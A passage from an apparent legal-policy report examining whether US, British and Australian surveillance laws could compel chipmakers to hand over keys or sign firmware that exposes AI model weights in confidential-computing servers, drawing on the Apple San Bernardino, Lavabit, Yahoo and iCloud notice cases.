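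Prosecutors replied that CALEA concerns the interception of live traffic on networks and does not mention data on a seized phone. They also argued that the clause on design limits only the powers that CALEA itself gives to agencies, not the courts' older powers. They were probably right about the wording of that clause, since it lists what "this subchapter" does not authorise. They were less persuasive on encryption, where Apple's argument rested on the purpose of the whole scheme. On the abandoned proposal, the government cited Supreme Court warnings against drawing conclusions from Congress's failure to pass a law.

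CALEA would give a chipmaker a weaker defense than it gave Apple, which could say that it ran messaging services. The Justice Department read the law's references to equipment manufacturers as covering only makers of the transmission and switching equipment that carriers use, which would leave out most server processors. On that reading, CALEA neither requires a chipmaker to help nor clearly excuses it, and the outcome would depend on how a judge interprets the law's silence.

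#### Whether writing code is too great a burden

Apple and the U.S. Department of Justice disagreed about a 1980 case known as *Mountain Bell*, in which the federal appeals court for the western states upheld an order to trace telephone calls. To carry it out, the telephone company had to program twelve computers. The Department of Justice cited this as proof that a court may order a company to write code. Apple replied that the "programming" consisted of a technician using a teletypewriter, that telephone companies already used such traces for their own purposes, and that the appeals court had called its ruling narrow.

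Apple had the stronger argument here, because neither *Mountain Bell* nor *New York Telephone* required a company to create something that would defeat its own product's security. *All Powerful?* (Zottola, 2021), a law-journal note, also concludes that the request to Apple fails the *New York Telephone* test. The government had a better answer to Apple's point about customers' trust, because courts had rejected the same complaint from the telephone companies.

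The two sides also disagreed about whether the software would endanger other phones. Prosecutors said it could run only on Farook's phone. Apple's engineer Erik Neuenschwander said that once the software existed, adapting it to another phone of the same model would probably take minutes. Both claims could be true, because a thief who stole the file could not make it run on another phone without Apple's signature, but Apple could easily sign more copies, and other courts could order it to.

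More orders would certainly have followed. James Comey, then director of the FBI, told Congress that he would "of course" use the Act again. Apple's motion, whose introduction appears in BrokeAndBroker's *READ FULL-TEXT Apple Inc Motion To Vacate* (2016), cites the Manhattan district attorney, who said he had 155 to 160 devices he wanted to open. Apple also asks in the motion what would stop the government from ordering it to write code that turns on a phone's microphone, and predicts that foreign governments would demand the same tool. The government argued that a court weighs only the order in front of it, and noted that the Supreme Court had upheld the order in *New York Telephone* while expecting the FBI to seek more like it.

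#### Whether a signature is speech

Apple argued that the order would violate the First Amendment by compelling it to speak. Courts had recognised that computer code can be protected speech, and programmers make many expressive choices when they write it. Apple added that it would have to sign the software cryptographically, "thereby endorsing code that it deems dangerous".

The government answered that the order compelled conduct and affected speech only incidentally, and that Apple could write the code however it liked as long as it worked. It said the code had no audience because nobody outside Apple would see it. It also pointed out that the legal system routinely compels speech, for example when a witness must testify. Apple also claimed that the order violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process, and the government rejected that claim in one page.

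### How the case ended

The judge had set a hearing for 22 March. On 10 March the U.S. Department of Justice told her that the FBI could not unlock the phone without Apple, and that it had no duty to search the entire federal government for another method. Apple countered by citing Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism official, who said that every expert he knew believed the NSA could open the phone.

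On 21 March the government asked to postpone the hearing because an outside party had shown the FBI a possible way into the phone. WYSU (2016) reported that day that if the method worked, the scope of the government's power would remain unsettled. The method worked, and a week later the government told the court that it no longer needed Apple's help. Pym (2016), in *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order*, cancelled her order and denied both sides' motions as moot. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that the outside party was Azimuth Security, a small Australian company.

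The unlock badly weakened the government's claim that only the vendor could help. In 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI unit handling the phone had been slow to consult another unit, which worked with a contractor that already had most of a solution. A judge in a later case might therefore question such a claim more closely before accepting it.

Pym never ruled on authority, burden, necessity or speech after hearing both sides. Her original order shows that a judge can be persuaded to sign such a demand after hearing only from the government, but the order was cancelled and is no longer binding.

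### Brooklyn and the rulings that followed

While Pym was waiting for the parties' arguments, Magistrate Judge James Orenstein refused a similar request in Brooklyn. The phone in that case came from a suspected methamphetamine dealer and ran an older operating system whose passcode Apple could already bypass. The government was therefore asking for less than it wanted in San Bernardino, and Apple had complied with many such orders before.

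On 29 February, Orenstein (2016) concluded in *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc* that the government had not shown that the All Writs Act allowed the order. In his view, a court could not use the Act to grant a power that Congress had considered and not adopted. Even if the Act had allowed the order, he would have used his discretion to refuse it. The Justice Department thought this reading reversed the Act's purpose, which it saw as supplying powers that Congress has not spelled out.

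On 7 March, the government asked a higher judge to review the decision, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc*. In its answering brief, Apple (2016) again relied on CALEA's exemption for information services and on *New York Telephone*. Then somebody gave investigators the passcode, and the government withdrew in April. Orenstein's reasoning may persuade other judges, but they need not follow it.

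In 2017, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama took the opposite view of a modest request. In *United States v. Blake*, it upheld an order telling Apple to help investigators get past an iPad's passcode. The defendants, not Apple, had challenged the order. Apple had already argued in its San Bernardino brief that the *Blake* order was different because it called only for "existing means". *Blake* is therefore good authority for making a company use an ability it already has, but weak authority for making it create a new one.

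Prosecutors have continued to ask communications companies for help. midpage's *In re United States* (2017) summarises a request under the Act to make a telephone provider intercept calls on a phone the government had given to a consenting witness. The product agents had used to record calls without the provider's help was no longer on sale. In 2018 Reuters reported that a court in Fresno, California, had declined to hold Facebook in contempt for failing to wiretap voice calls on its Messenger service. The judge's reasons are sealed, so other companies cannot rely on them.

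### Keys the vendor already has

Much of Apple's argument does not apply when the government demands an existing key, because the vendor does not have to write any software. The best-known American case concerns Lavabit, a small encrypted email service in Texas. In June 2013 the FBI obtained an order to record who was communicating with one Lavabit customer, widely understood to be Edward Snowden. Lavabit encrypted its connections, so the government demanded the private key that protected them, which also protected the traffic of about 400,000 other users.

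Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, offered to collect the data on the one account himself, but the government did not accept his terms. When the judge ordered him to surrender the key, he delivered it as eleven pages of tiny print. The judge then fined him $5,000 a day until he provided it in a usable form. Levison did so after two days and shut the service down.

In April 2014 a federal appeals court upheld the contempt penalty against Lavabit because the company had not properly raised its objections before the trial judge. The court did not decide whether the pen-register law lets the government demand a key that exposes every customer, or whether such a demand violates the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches. The case mainly shows the value of hiring a lawyer early enough to preserve objections for appeal, though it is often cited as proof that the government can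 take a company's master key.

In a footnote to its San Bernardino brief, the U.S. Department of Justice wrote that the FBI could not change the phone's software without Apple's source code and its "private electronic signature". The department said it had not demanded these because it thought Apple would find that even less acceptable, but that handing them over might require less work from Apple's programmers, if Apple preferred that option. The footnote cited Lavabit and mentioned the contempt penalty, but not the narrow ground on which the appeals court upheld it.

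Apple called this an implicit threat, as did emptywheel's *DOJ's Clear Threat to Go After Apple's Source Code* (2016), a commentary on national-security law. The commentary also noted that the constitutional arguments seemed to concern code that did not yet exist. A company ordered only to copy a file would have difficulty arguing that the government had forced it to write something. Elsewhere in its brief, the government called the source code and signature "the keys to the kingdom". It also conceded, citing Apple's evidence, that the FBI might not know enough about Apple's software to use them. The FBI might also not know enough to use a chipmaker's signing key, at least at first, because manufacturers keep the workings of their microcode confidential.

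The government meets less resistance when a key opens only one customer's device. In early 2025 the FBI served Microsoft with a warrant in a fraud investigation in Guam, and Microsoft supplied the recovery keys for three laptops encrypted with BitLocker, the disk encryption built into Windows. Microsoft had copies of the keys in its cloud, and without them it could not have complied. HotHardware's *Microsoft Gave BitLocker Encryption Keys To The FBI, Report Claims* reports that Microsoft says it gets about 20 such requests a year and often cannot help because the user never stored the key with the company. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Shared BitLocker Keys With FBI, Raising Privacy Fears* quotes a government forensic expert who admitted in 2025 that his agency had no tools to break into BitLocker devices.

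### A chipmaker and one server

Chipmakers hold some secrets of the BitLocker kind and some of the Lavabit kind, and would have to create other things from scratch.

| Request to a chipmaker | What exists already | What somebody must make | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip's provisioning secret | The secret, at Intel | Nothing | BitLocker recovery keys |
| The firmware signing key or root certificate key | The key | Nothing for the handover; later, firmware or false certificates | Lavabit |
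| A certificate for a chip that does not exist | The certificate key | One false certificate | None close |
| Signed malicious firmware for one server | The signing key and the source code | The firmware and its signature | San Bernardino |

Handing over a root key is the most dangerous request in the table, but it is among the least laborious, since copying a key takes less work than writing a patch. A sensible judge would count the danger to other customers as part of the burden. If a security module prevents the key from leaving the device, the chipmaker cannot surrender it as a file. The government would then have to ask the chipmaker to sign something, and the chipmaker could raise the same objections Apple did.

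If investigators had a warrant for data on a rented server and asked the chipmaker to sign firmware that would let them read it, the chipmaker would argue that it is too remote from the case. It does not own the server, has probably never dealt with the person renting it and may not know where the chip is. But the Justice Department argued that Apple was closely connected to Farook's phone because the phone would run nothing without Apple's signature, and that argument applies equally to a chipmaker. NVIDIA also runs a service that customers' verifiers consult during attestation, so its connection with the chip continues after the sale.

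The burden on a chipmaker is harder to estimate. A patch that changes one instruction might need only a few engineers, but the danger to other customers could be greater than in Apple's case. Apple's signing process routinely ties software to one phone, whereas a microcode patch would load on any processor of the same type unless the chipmaker added a check for one chip's identity. The commercial damage could also be worse. People buy iPhones for many reasons, but confidential computing has little value to a customer who thinks the vendor will sign false firmware on request.

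Whether the chipmaker's help was necessary would depend on what else the investigators could do. If they could order the customer to produce the data, or seize the server and use a flaw in the chip, the chipmaker could fairly say that they did not need its help. The cheap device that Chuang and colleagues built to extract attestation keys from Intel servers would support that argument. The government might still prevail by showing that it needed secrecy. In *New York Telephone*, the FBI could have attached its equipment another way, but that would have alerted the suspects, and the Supreme Court accepted this as a reason to compel help. A subpoena would likewise alert the customer to the investigation, while a signed patch loaded onto the server might not.

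On these facts, a US judge could plausibly grant or refuse an order for new firmware. An order for a single chip's existing secret looks considerably easier to obtain, although the government would still need a legal basis for demanding a key that is not itself evidence of a crime.

No judge reached the compelled-speech argument in Apple's case, but it would be stronger for a chipmaker ordered to certify a false chip as genuine. An attestation certificate exists to assure customers that a chip is genuine, so it has an audience, which the government said Apple's code lacked. The comparison with testimony also fails, because a court compels a witness to tell the truth but would be compelling the chipmaker to certify something false.

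## US intelligence directives and the CLOUD Act

Investigators who use the All Writs Act need a criminal case. American intelligence agencies collecting information inside the United States work under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which requires neither a crime nor a public hearing. From 2008 until June 2026, Section 702 of FISA let the agencies demand help from technology companies without a judge's approval for each demand. No court has publicly ruled on whether a chipmaker had to comply.

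### How a Section 702 directive worked

Section 702 let the agencies target persons, including companies, who were not American and whom they reasonably believed to be abroad. This excluded American AI developers, but a foreign developer that rented an American server could have been a target if its model's weights counted as foreign intelligence, for example because a foreign army used the model.

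According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submitted a yearly certification setting out their procedures for the surveillance, including how they would search what they collected. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, then approved the certification for up to a year or ordered changes. The court did not receive a request for each target. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a report by the anoni.net community, cites an official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025.

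The government could then send a directive to any "electronic communication service provider". The company had to immediately provide all the "information, facilities, or assistance" necessary for the collection, while keeping the collection secret and disrupting the target's service as little as possible. The government paid the company for its help, and the law protected the company from lawsuits over it.

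The statute does not specify what "assistance" includes. In 2017 Senator Ron Wyden asked whether the government needed the court's approval before telling a company to alter the encryption in its product. In a written answer reported by ZDNet that December, the government said it did not need approval and had not so far had to ask the court to enforce such a demand. It did not disclose whether any company had received one and quietly complied.

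A company that objected could ask the surveillance court to change or cancel the directive. The judge had five days to decide whether the challenge was frivolous and normally another 30 to rule on it. The judge could grant it only if the directive broke the statute or was otherwise unlawful. If the company refused to comply, the Attorney General could ask the court to compel it, and further refusal was contempt. Yahoo fought directives under a similar temporary law in 2007 and 2008 and lost in both the surveillance court and its court of appeal. Papers unsealed in 2014 showed that the government had asked for a fine of $250,000 a day.

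Apple was in a much better position in 2016 because it could argue in open court, with public support, that the work was too burdensome. To challenge a Section 702 directive, a company had to start its own secret case, and the statute did not require a judge to weigh the burden first. The company could still argue that the help was unnecessary or interfered too much with the service.

### From access to messages to access to equipment

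The government could issue a directive only to a provider, so a chipmaker's first defence would have been that it was not a provider. The older definition, reproduced in LegalFix's *§ 1881. Definitions*, covered telephone carriers, electronic communication services, remote computing services and "any other communication service provider who has access to wire or electronic communications", in transit or in storage.

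In 2022 the surveillance court ruled that a company whose name is still secret fell outside this definition. The court of appeal agreed in 2023 and noted that Congress could broaden the definition. The New York Times later reported that the dispute concerned a data centre for cloud computing.

Congress closed the gap in April 2024 with a clause covering any other service provider with "access to equipment that is being or may be used to transmit or store" communications, according to the official text on GovInfo. A provider can now be covered even if it offers no communication service and cannot access the messages themselves. Congress also added custodians to the officers, employees and agents whom a directive could bind.

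The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) lists four exclusions from the clause: public accommodations such as hotels, dwellings, community facilities and places that serve food. They apply only to an entity that "serves primarily as" one of these. Congress presumably exempted restaurants because the clause could otherwise have covered them, and critics cited the exclusions to show how broad the rest of the clause was. The Justice Department promised in a letter to apply the clause only to the type of company in the court case, but a later Attorney General could withdraw that policy.

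#### Four companies behind one rented server

A developer that rents a server to run its model depends on several companies, and the definition treats them differently.

| Company | Provider before 2024? | Provider after 2024? | What it could supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud operator | Yes | Yes | The encrypted weights, network traffic and control of the server |
| Data-centre landlord | Probably not | Yes | Physical access to the server |
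| Chipmaker with an online attestation service | Arguable | Probably, for that service | Attestation records; keys or signed firmware on a broad reading of "assistance" |
| Chipmaker that only sells chips | Unlikely | Doubtful | Keys or signed firmware on a broad reading of "assistance" |

A cloud operator clearly qualifies as a remote computing service, which Casemine's *18 U.S.C. § 2711* defines as "the provision to the public of computer storage or processing services". The operator holds the weights only in encrypted form, but it controls the server and the network, so its assistance might include loading a malicious patch or diverting the developer's connection to a false machine.

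The landlord rents out floor space, power and cooling. It cannot read anybody's messages, but it can let people into the server room. This matters because the attack in *TEE.fail* requires physical access to the machine. The government could use a directive to the landlord to get that access and try the attack without telling the chipmaker.

Chipmakers that run attestation services are harder to classify. NVIDIA's service processes data that customers' verifiers send over the internet, which looks something like remote computing. The company also has access to the servers that carry those messages, and the 2024 clause, read literally, requires nothing more. The old definition was already broad in its clause on electronic communication services, which the privacy lawyer Peter Swire called the key one in testimony that Alston & Bird published. US courts have applied that term to employers that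 merely ran an email system for their staff. If that is enough, almost every large company provides an electronic communication service.

NVIDIA could answer that being a provider for one purpose does not make a company a provider for every purpose. Courts applying the same terms in privacy cases usually ask what the company did with the particular messages at issue. An attestation service receives signatures and measurements, not the model's weights. The government's best reply is that Section 702 allowed collection "from or with the assistance of" a provider, so the company that helps need not be the one that holds the information. On balance, the government had a good claim to the service's own records and a much weaker claim to a signature on malicious firmware.

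A company that only sells chips provides a product, not a service, and normally has no access to the equipment after the sale. The government could argue that firmware updates are a continuing service and that a signing key is a form of access, because the chip will run any firmware the vendor signs. That stretches the meaning of "access", since a signing key does not let the vendor reach a server in somebody else's building, and another party still has to load the firmware. The better reading excludes this company, unless providing email to its staff is enough to qualify it. The surveillance court may have decided otherwise in a sealed ruling that outsiders would not know about.

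### A repealed law with directives still in force

The 2024 law set Section 702 to expire on 20 April 2026. Congress postponed the date but then failed to agree on a renewal, so the automatic repeal took effect on 12 June 2026. The repeal removed all of Title VII of FISA, which contains Section 702.

Collection continued because the transition rules keep existing orders, authorisations and directives in force until they expire. The Congressional Research Service notes that the court can still enforce them and that companies keep their protection from lawsuits. Legislators and their aides say that the court approved a new one-year certification in March 2026, although the order is unpublished. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives 17 March 2027 as the last day of collection, the date that the Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy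 group, had also calculated.

Some commentators expected companies to challenge the surviving directives. McDaniel (2026) reported in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that people on all sides thought such challenges would eventually fail, though some legislators feared that companies would stop helping in the meantime. A 2008 precedent favours the government. The surveillance court held that directives under the earlier temporary law survived its expiry because the transition rule had kept them in effect.

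It is less clear whether the government could now send a first directive to a company that had never received one. The government would argue that the March authorisation is still in effect and includes the power to issue directives. A chipmaker could answer that the transition rule preserves only what the government had already issued.

#### Renewal and the bills to narrow it

Supporters of Section 702 want to restore it before the new Congress meets in January. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reported that the Republican senator Mike Rounds described a plan to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress nearly always passes. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wants to act quickly because he expects next year's version to be "very different". Wyden opposes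 renewal without major changes and told Sledge that he has never felt so close to real reform.

As of 18 November, negotiators from the two chambers had not agreed on whether the defence bill would include Section 702. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, published on 4 December, reports no vote since then.

Most of the public argument is about whether the FBI should need a warrant to search messages collected under Section 702 for Americans' communications. A warrant rule would matter little to a chipmaker, because it governs what officials do after a company has helped. Two other proposals would matter more. A Senate bill, S. 3893, would narrow the definition of a provider and add a warrant rule, while a House bill, H.R. 8035, would extend Section 702 unchanged.

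The other proposal, in Wyden's Government Surveillance Reform Act (introduced in 2023 and again in 2026), would require the surveillance court to approve technical assistance in advance. The government would have to show that the help was necessary, narrowly tailored and not an undue burden on the provider or on customers who were not targets. The provider could ignore any demand that the court's order did not describe. A chipmaker could then raise Apple's main objections before signing anything, though still in secret.

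If nothing passes, the government may look for other ways to collect the same intelligence. In June the Republican senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley asked the administration to do so and, if necessary, to draft an executive order authorising surveillance. An executive order can instruct the agencies, but it probably could not by itself legally oblige a private company to help them. If the agencies lost the power to compel companies, they would have more reason to ask for voluntary help or to steal what they needed.

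### What an order against one target can require

When the March authorisation expires, the government will generally have to use Title I of FISA, the part that dates from 1978. It must apply to the surveillance court for each target and show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent and uses the place or equipment to be monitored. A developer that a foreign government directed and controlled could qualify, but a private developer would not qualify merely for being foreign.

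Title I is much stricter than Section 702 about targets but looser about who can be ordered to help. A judge may order a carrier, "landlord, custodian, or other specified person" to provide all the information, facilities or technical assistance needed for the surveillance. The government therefore wouldn't have to argue that the chipmaker counts as a provider, and its lawyer could name the company in the application.

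The chipmaker would have two decent objections, both from a case about cars. In the early 2000s the FBI obtained orders against the company that ran a vehicle's built-in emergency-call system, so that agents could use the system to listen to conversations in the vehicle. The federal criminal wiretap law has nearly the same list as Title I of who can be ordered to help. In 2003 the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that "other person" in that list covers someone who provides a service to the target and is uniquely placed to help, and that the company qualified. But the customer could not use the emergency service while the FBI was listening, and the court held that this broke the rule that surveillance must cause only a minimum of interference.

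A chipmaker is uniquely placed to sign its firmware, but it is doubtful that it provides a service to the target, for the same reasons that its connection to a case under the All Writs Act would be doubtful. The second objection, interference with the service, looks stronger. A malicious patch would destroy the confidentiality that the customer had paid for, which is arguably worse than blocking an emergency call. The government would say that every wiretap destroys confidentiality and that the server would keep working normally. The appeals court in the car case was concerned with a service that stopped, so a judge could rule for either side.

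### Yahoo's email scanner

The closest known case of secretly compelled engineering in the United States became public in October 2016, when Reuters reported that Yahoo had built software in 2015 to search all its users' incoming email for specific information US officials wanted. The New York Times reported that the software looked for a digital signature linked to a state-backed foreign terrorist group, and that Yahoo had adapted its existing filter for spam, malware and child abuse images. Yahoo stored matching messages for the FBI.

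Yahoo called the Reuters report misleading and said that the scanning it described did not exist on its systems. The denial was in the present tense, so it did not rule out earlier scanning, and officials had told the New York Times that the collection had ended. The order is still secret, and press accounts disagree about its legal basis. Some of Reuters's sources placed it under Section 702, while the Times described an individual order from a surveillance court judge, which suggests Title I. If the Times account is correct, a judge approved searching every user's mail to watch one target.

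According to Reuters, Yahoo's executives complied partly because they expected to lose a legal challenge, as the company had in 2008. They went to the email engineers without telling the security team, which found the program within weeks and at first thought hackers had installed it. Alex Stamos, the head of security, resigned when he learned that the chief executive had approved it. He reportedly told his staff that a programming flaw could have let outsiders read the stored messages.

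The case shows that an American company will secretly change its own software when an intelligence order requires it. It is not a full precedent for signed chip firmware, because Yahoo changed a filter on servers it owned and ran, and did not have to sign a false product or send anything to a customer's machine. Yahoo's own specialists also found out within weeks, and the press within about a year and a half. Like Yahoo's, a chipmaker's management would have to tell its security engineers or risk that they find the malicious firmware and treat it as a break-in.

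### The CLOUD Act and data in other countries

The Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act of 2018, or CLOUD Act, often comes up in European debates about American technology. It grew out of a drug investigation in which Microsoft refused, in 2013, to hand over emails stored in Dublin, arguing that an American warrant did not reach Ireland. An appeals court agreed in 2016. Congress passed the CLOUD Act while the Supreme Court was considering the case, which the Court then dismissed as moot.

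The Act requires a provider to preserve or disclose data within its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. It created no new kind of warrant. Investigators still need the warrant, court order or subpoena that the older law on stored communications requires, and the company must be under the jurisdiction of American courts.

On 10 June 2025 a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, under oath. A senator asked whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without France's agreement. Carniaux said that he could not, but that no such transfer had ever happened and that Microsoft resists requests without a proper legal basis. His answer attracted much attention, though it only restated what the Act had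 required since 2018. It concerned data that Microsoft holds, and nobody had asked him about altering a product.

The Act also lets the United States make agreements under which each country's investigators can send orders directly to companies in the other. Britain and Australia have such agreements. The Act bars these agreements from requiring providers to be able to decrypt data or preventing them from doing so, but it does not stop either country from imposing a duty to decrypt through its own law.

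#### Why stored data is easier to reach than a signing key

The CLOUD Act applies only to electronic communication services and remote computing services. FISA's wider clause about access to equipment does not apply to the CLOUD Act. A company that only sells chips is therefore outside the Act. A chip seller that also provides a covered service would be subject to it only for data connected with that service.

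The Act also limits what a provider must disclose to the contents of communications and to records or other information about a customer, and a firmware signing key fits neither category. Prosecutors could argue that a chip's provisioning secret is information about the customer who uses the chip, but the secret identifies the chip, which the vendor usually sold to someone other than that user.

The CLOUD Act covers disclosure and does not require a provider to write software, sign it or issue a false certificate. A company with little to disclose can comply and reveal almost nothing. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, when the messaging service Signal received a grand jury subpoena in October 2026, it supplied only the dates an account was created and last connected. A FISA order can also demand "assistance", so it is the greater worry for a vendor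 that can sign software.

The CLOUD Act could still help an investigator obtain a model's weights. A warrant could require an American cloud operator to hand over the encrypted weights even if the server were in Frankfurt. If the chipmaker's attestation service kept records, those might show which chip the developer's key server had accepted, and so which chip to impersonate. To get the decryption key, the investigator would also need the chipmaker's keys or signature, and would have to find authority in the All Writs Act or FISA to demand them.

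## Technical capability notices in Britain and Australia

Outside telephone networks, American law leaves judges to decide whether a word such as "assistance" includes building something new. British and Australian law explicitly allows a minister to order a company to build or keep the ability to help the authorities before any particular investigation needs it. This order is called a technical capability notice.

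### What a British minister can order

Section 253 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* lets the Secretary of State, in practice the Home Secretary, give a notice to a "relevant operator". The notice must be necessary to ensure that the operator can provide help that a warrant or similar authorisation might require, and its demands must be proportionate. The authorities still need the warrant or authorisation itself before they can read anything.

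Ministers can impose only the kinds of obligation listed in regulations. *The Investigatory Powers (Technical Capability) Regulations 2018* lists two that matter for trusted hardware. A company may have to keep the ability to remove electronic protection that it, or somebody acting on its behalf, applied, where this is reasonably practicable. It may also have to provide the capability for "interference with equipment", the Act's term for hacking, and develop whatever systems that requires.

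The minister must first consult the company and consider the cost, the technical feasibility and the number of users. A Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, must then approve the notice, but reviews the minister's conclusions only as a court would in judicial review. The company can refer the notice back to the minister and need not comply with the disputed part in the meantime. A technical board and a Judicial Commissioner then report on it, and the minister can confirm the notice only if the head of the commissioners agrees.

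Parliament amended the Act in 2024. Notices now lapse after two years unless the minister renews them or adds to them. While a notice is under review at a company's request, the company may not change the services concerned in ways that would reduce its ability to help with warrants. For example, if the notice covered a chipmaker's stored copies of chip secrets, the chipmaker could not erase them during the review. The minister can also require a company that has helped with warrants before to give advance warning of specified changes. This requirement does not need a commissioner's approval.

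The government can give a notice to a company abroad and require it to act there, but its power to enforce the notice is narrower. Under the Act, it can sue a foreign company over a notice that relates to intercepting communications or obtaining data about them, but not over one that relates to equipment interference. An American chipmaker that refused to prepare malicious firmware would therefore be breaking British law, but the government could not sue it in this way unless a court treated it as a person in the United Kingdom.

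### Whether a chipmaker is a telecommunications operator

A relevant operator is a postal operator, a telecommunications operator or a company that plans to become either. *Part 9 Miscellaneous and general provisions* of the Act defines a telecommunications operator as one that offers a telecommunications service to people in the United Kingdom or "controls or provides a telecommunication system" with a British connection. The 2024 amendments added systems located and controlled abroad that another company uses to serve people in Britain. A service counts if it helps people create, manage or store "communications", which include data of any description, so a cloud operator easily qualifies.

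A company that only sells processors probably does not, because its chips become part of somebody else's system, which the chipmaker neither controls nor provides. The government could argue that signing power is a form of control, but that reading is as strained as calling it "access" under Section 702.

NVIDIA is more exposed because it also runs online services. Its attestation service might make it an operator, and its game-streaming service, which has millions of users, almost certainly does. The number of users matters because the 2018 regulations exempt operators that serve no more than 10,000 people from the duties on interception and equipment interference. NVIDIA could still object that streaming games does not make it answerable for a GPU in another company's datacentre. Section 253 does not clearly settle this, and there is no known ruling on it.

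Even if a chipmaker is an operator, the duty to remove electronic protection fits its position badly. In the example of the rented server, the developer, not the chipmaker, encrypted the model's weights. The duty to enable equipment interference fits better, since malicious firmware plainly interferes with equipment. But the government would find this duty the hardest to enforce against an American company.

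### Apple and Advanced Data Protection

The best-known use of section 253 concerns iCloud, Apple's online storage service. An optional setting, Advanced Data Protection, keeps the encryption keys on the devices of users who turn it on, so Apple cannot read what they store, even if it receives a warrant.

The Home Office reportedly gave Apple a technical capability notice in January 2025, and the Washington Post reported it in February. According to *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, an account of the litigation by the campaign group Privacy International, the notice reportedly required Apple to remain able to provide any data that its users anywhere in the world stored on iCloud. The government has neither confirmed nor denied that the notice exists. A few weeks after the Post's report, Apple stopped offering its Advanced Data Protection setting to new users in Britain and told existing users that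 they would have to turn it off to keep their iCloud accounts.

Apple also brought a claim in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about surveillance. The Home Office wanted to keep even the existence of the claim secret. In April 2025 the tribunal refused and disclosed that Apple was challenging the Home Secretary over the power to give technical capability notices. Privacy International, the civil-liberties group Liberty and two individuals brought a separate claim.

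The American government objected too. President Trump compared the demand to "something that you hear about with China", and a British official told the Financial Times in July that the vice-president was very annoyed about it. The demand's reported scope also seemed to conflict with the two countries' data-sharing agreement, which bars each from intentionally targeting the other's citizens. On 19 August Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a "back door" into Americans' encrypted data.

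On 1 October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September, reportedly limited to British users. Two senior British figures told the newspaper that the Americans were no longer pressing Britain to withdraw it. American pressure seems to have protected Americans but not British users. If a chipmaker hoped for similar support from Washington, that support might also cover only its American customers.

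The tribunal then dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026. In a November judgment on secrecy, the tribunal said the parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027 (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). The tribunal will not rule before then on whether section 253 allows a demand like the one Apple reportedly received.

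#### Why Apple could withdraw the feature

Advanced Data Protection was an optional part of a service that Apple ran and could change country by country. Without it, Apple holds the keys to much of what users store and so can comply with a warrant. The Record's *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access* concludes that Apple effectively complied by withdrawing the setting, although this could not have satisfied a demand for worldwide data. British users also learned from the withdrawal that they had lost the protection, without Apple having to mention a notice.

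A chipmaker has no equally simple way out. It could stop selling chips with confidential computing in Britain, but the chips already in datacentres would keep working. It could publish firmware that turns the feature off, but operators might not install it. Its strongest option would be to revoke the certificates of chips in Britain, so that attestation failed for any customer who checked for revocation. But it may not know which chips are in Britain.

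Revocation would also have a different effect from Apple's withdrawal, because when attestation fails, the developer's key server keeps the decryption key and neither the chipmaker nor the state gets the weights. The state would gain only if the developer carried on without the protection, because the cloud operator could then read the server's memory. Since 2024 a minister has been able to give one operator a notice to secure another's help, so a chipmaker could argue that it had complied by restoring the cloud operator's access. If the developer left instead, that argument would fail, and the minister could still demand firmware that kept the attestation valid.

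### Australia's list of providers

Australia's Assistance and Access Act of 2018 created three ways to obtain a company's help.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Must the company comply? | Can it cover a new capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance request | Heads of police and anti-corruption agencies and of three intelligence agencies | No | Yes |
| Technical assistance notice | Heads of police and anti-corruption agencies and of ASIO, the domestic security service | Yes | No |
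| Technical capability notice | The Attorney-General, with the communications minister's approval | Yes | Yes, but not a new ability to remove electronic protection |

The two compulsory notices must serve national security or the enforcement of laws against serious crime, meaning offences punishable by three years or more in prison. Voluntary requests can serve broader purposes, since Australia's foreign intelligence service may make them in the interests of "national economic wellbeing", which could plausibly include obtaining a foreign company's model weights.

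A chipmaker would have trouble arguing that the Act does not apply to it. The Act lists fifteen categories of provider, including makers of components for customers' equipment, makers of data-processing devices likely to be used in Australia, and developers of software for computers connected to an Australian network. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA fall into at least the last two.

Among other things, a notice can require a company to remove its own electronic protection, provide technical information, install software or help modify a technology. It can also require the company to help conceal a covert operation, but this item on the list excludes false or misleading statements and dishonest conduct. The list covers malicious firmware more easily than a certificate for a chip that does not exist. Such a certificate is hard to describe as anything but a false statement, so the government would have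 to justify it under an item other than concealment.

Before giving a capability notice, the Attorney-General must normally allow the company 28 days to respond. The company can then ask for an assessment by a technical expert and a retired judge. The Attorney-General must consider their report but may overrule it, and no serving judge has to approve the notice, so this check is weaker than Britain's. A notice lasts at most a year unless the company agrees to extend it.

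### A systemic weakness and a patch for one server

Australian law has an important protection that section 253 lacks. No request or notice may make a company build a "systemic weakness" into a form of electronic protection or prevent it from repairing such a weakness. A request or notice that does either has no legal effect. Electronic protection includes authentication as well as encryption.

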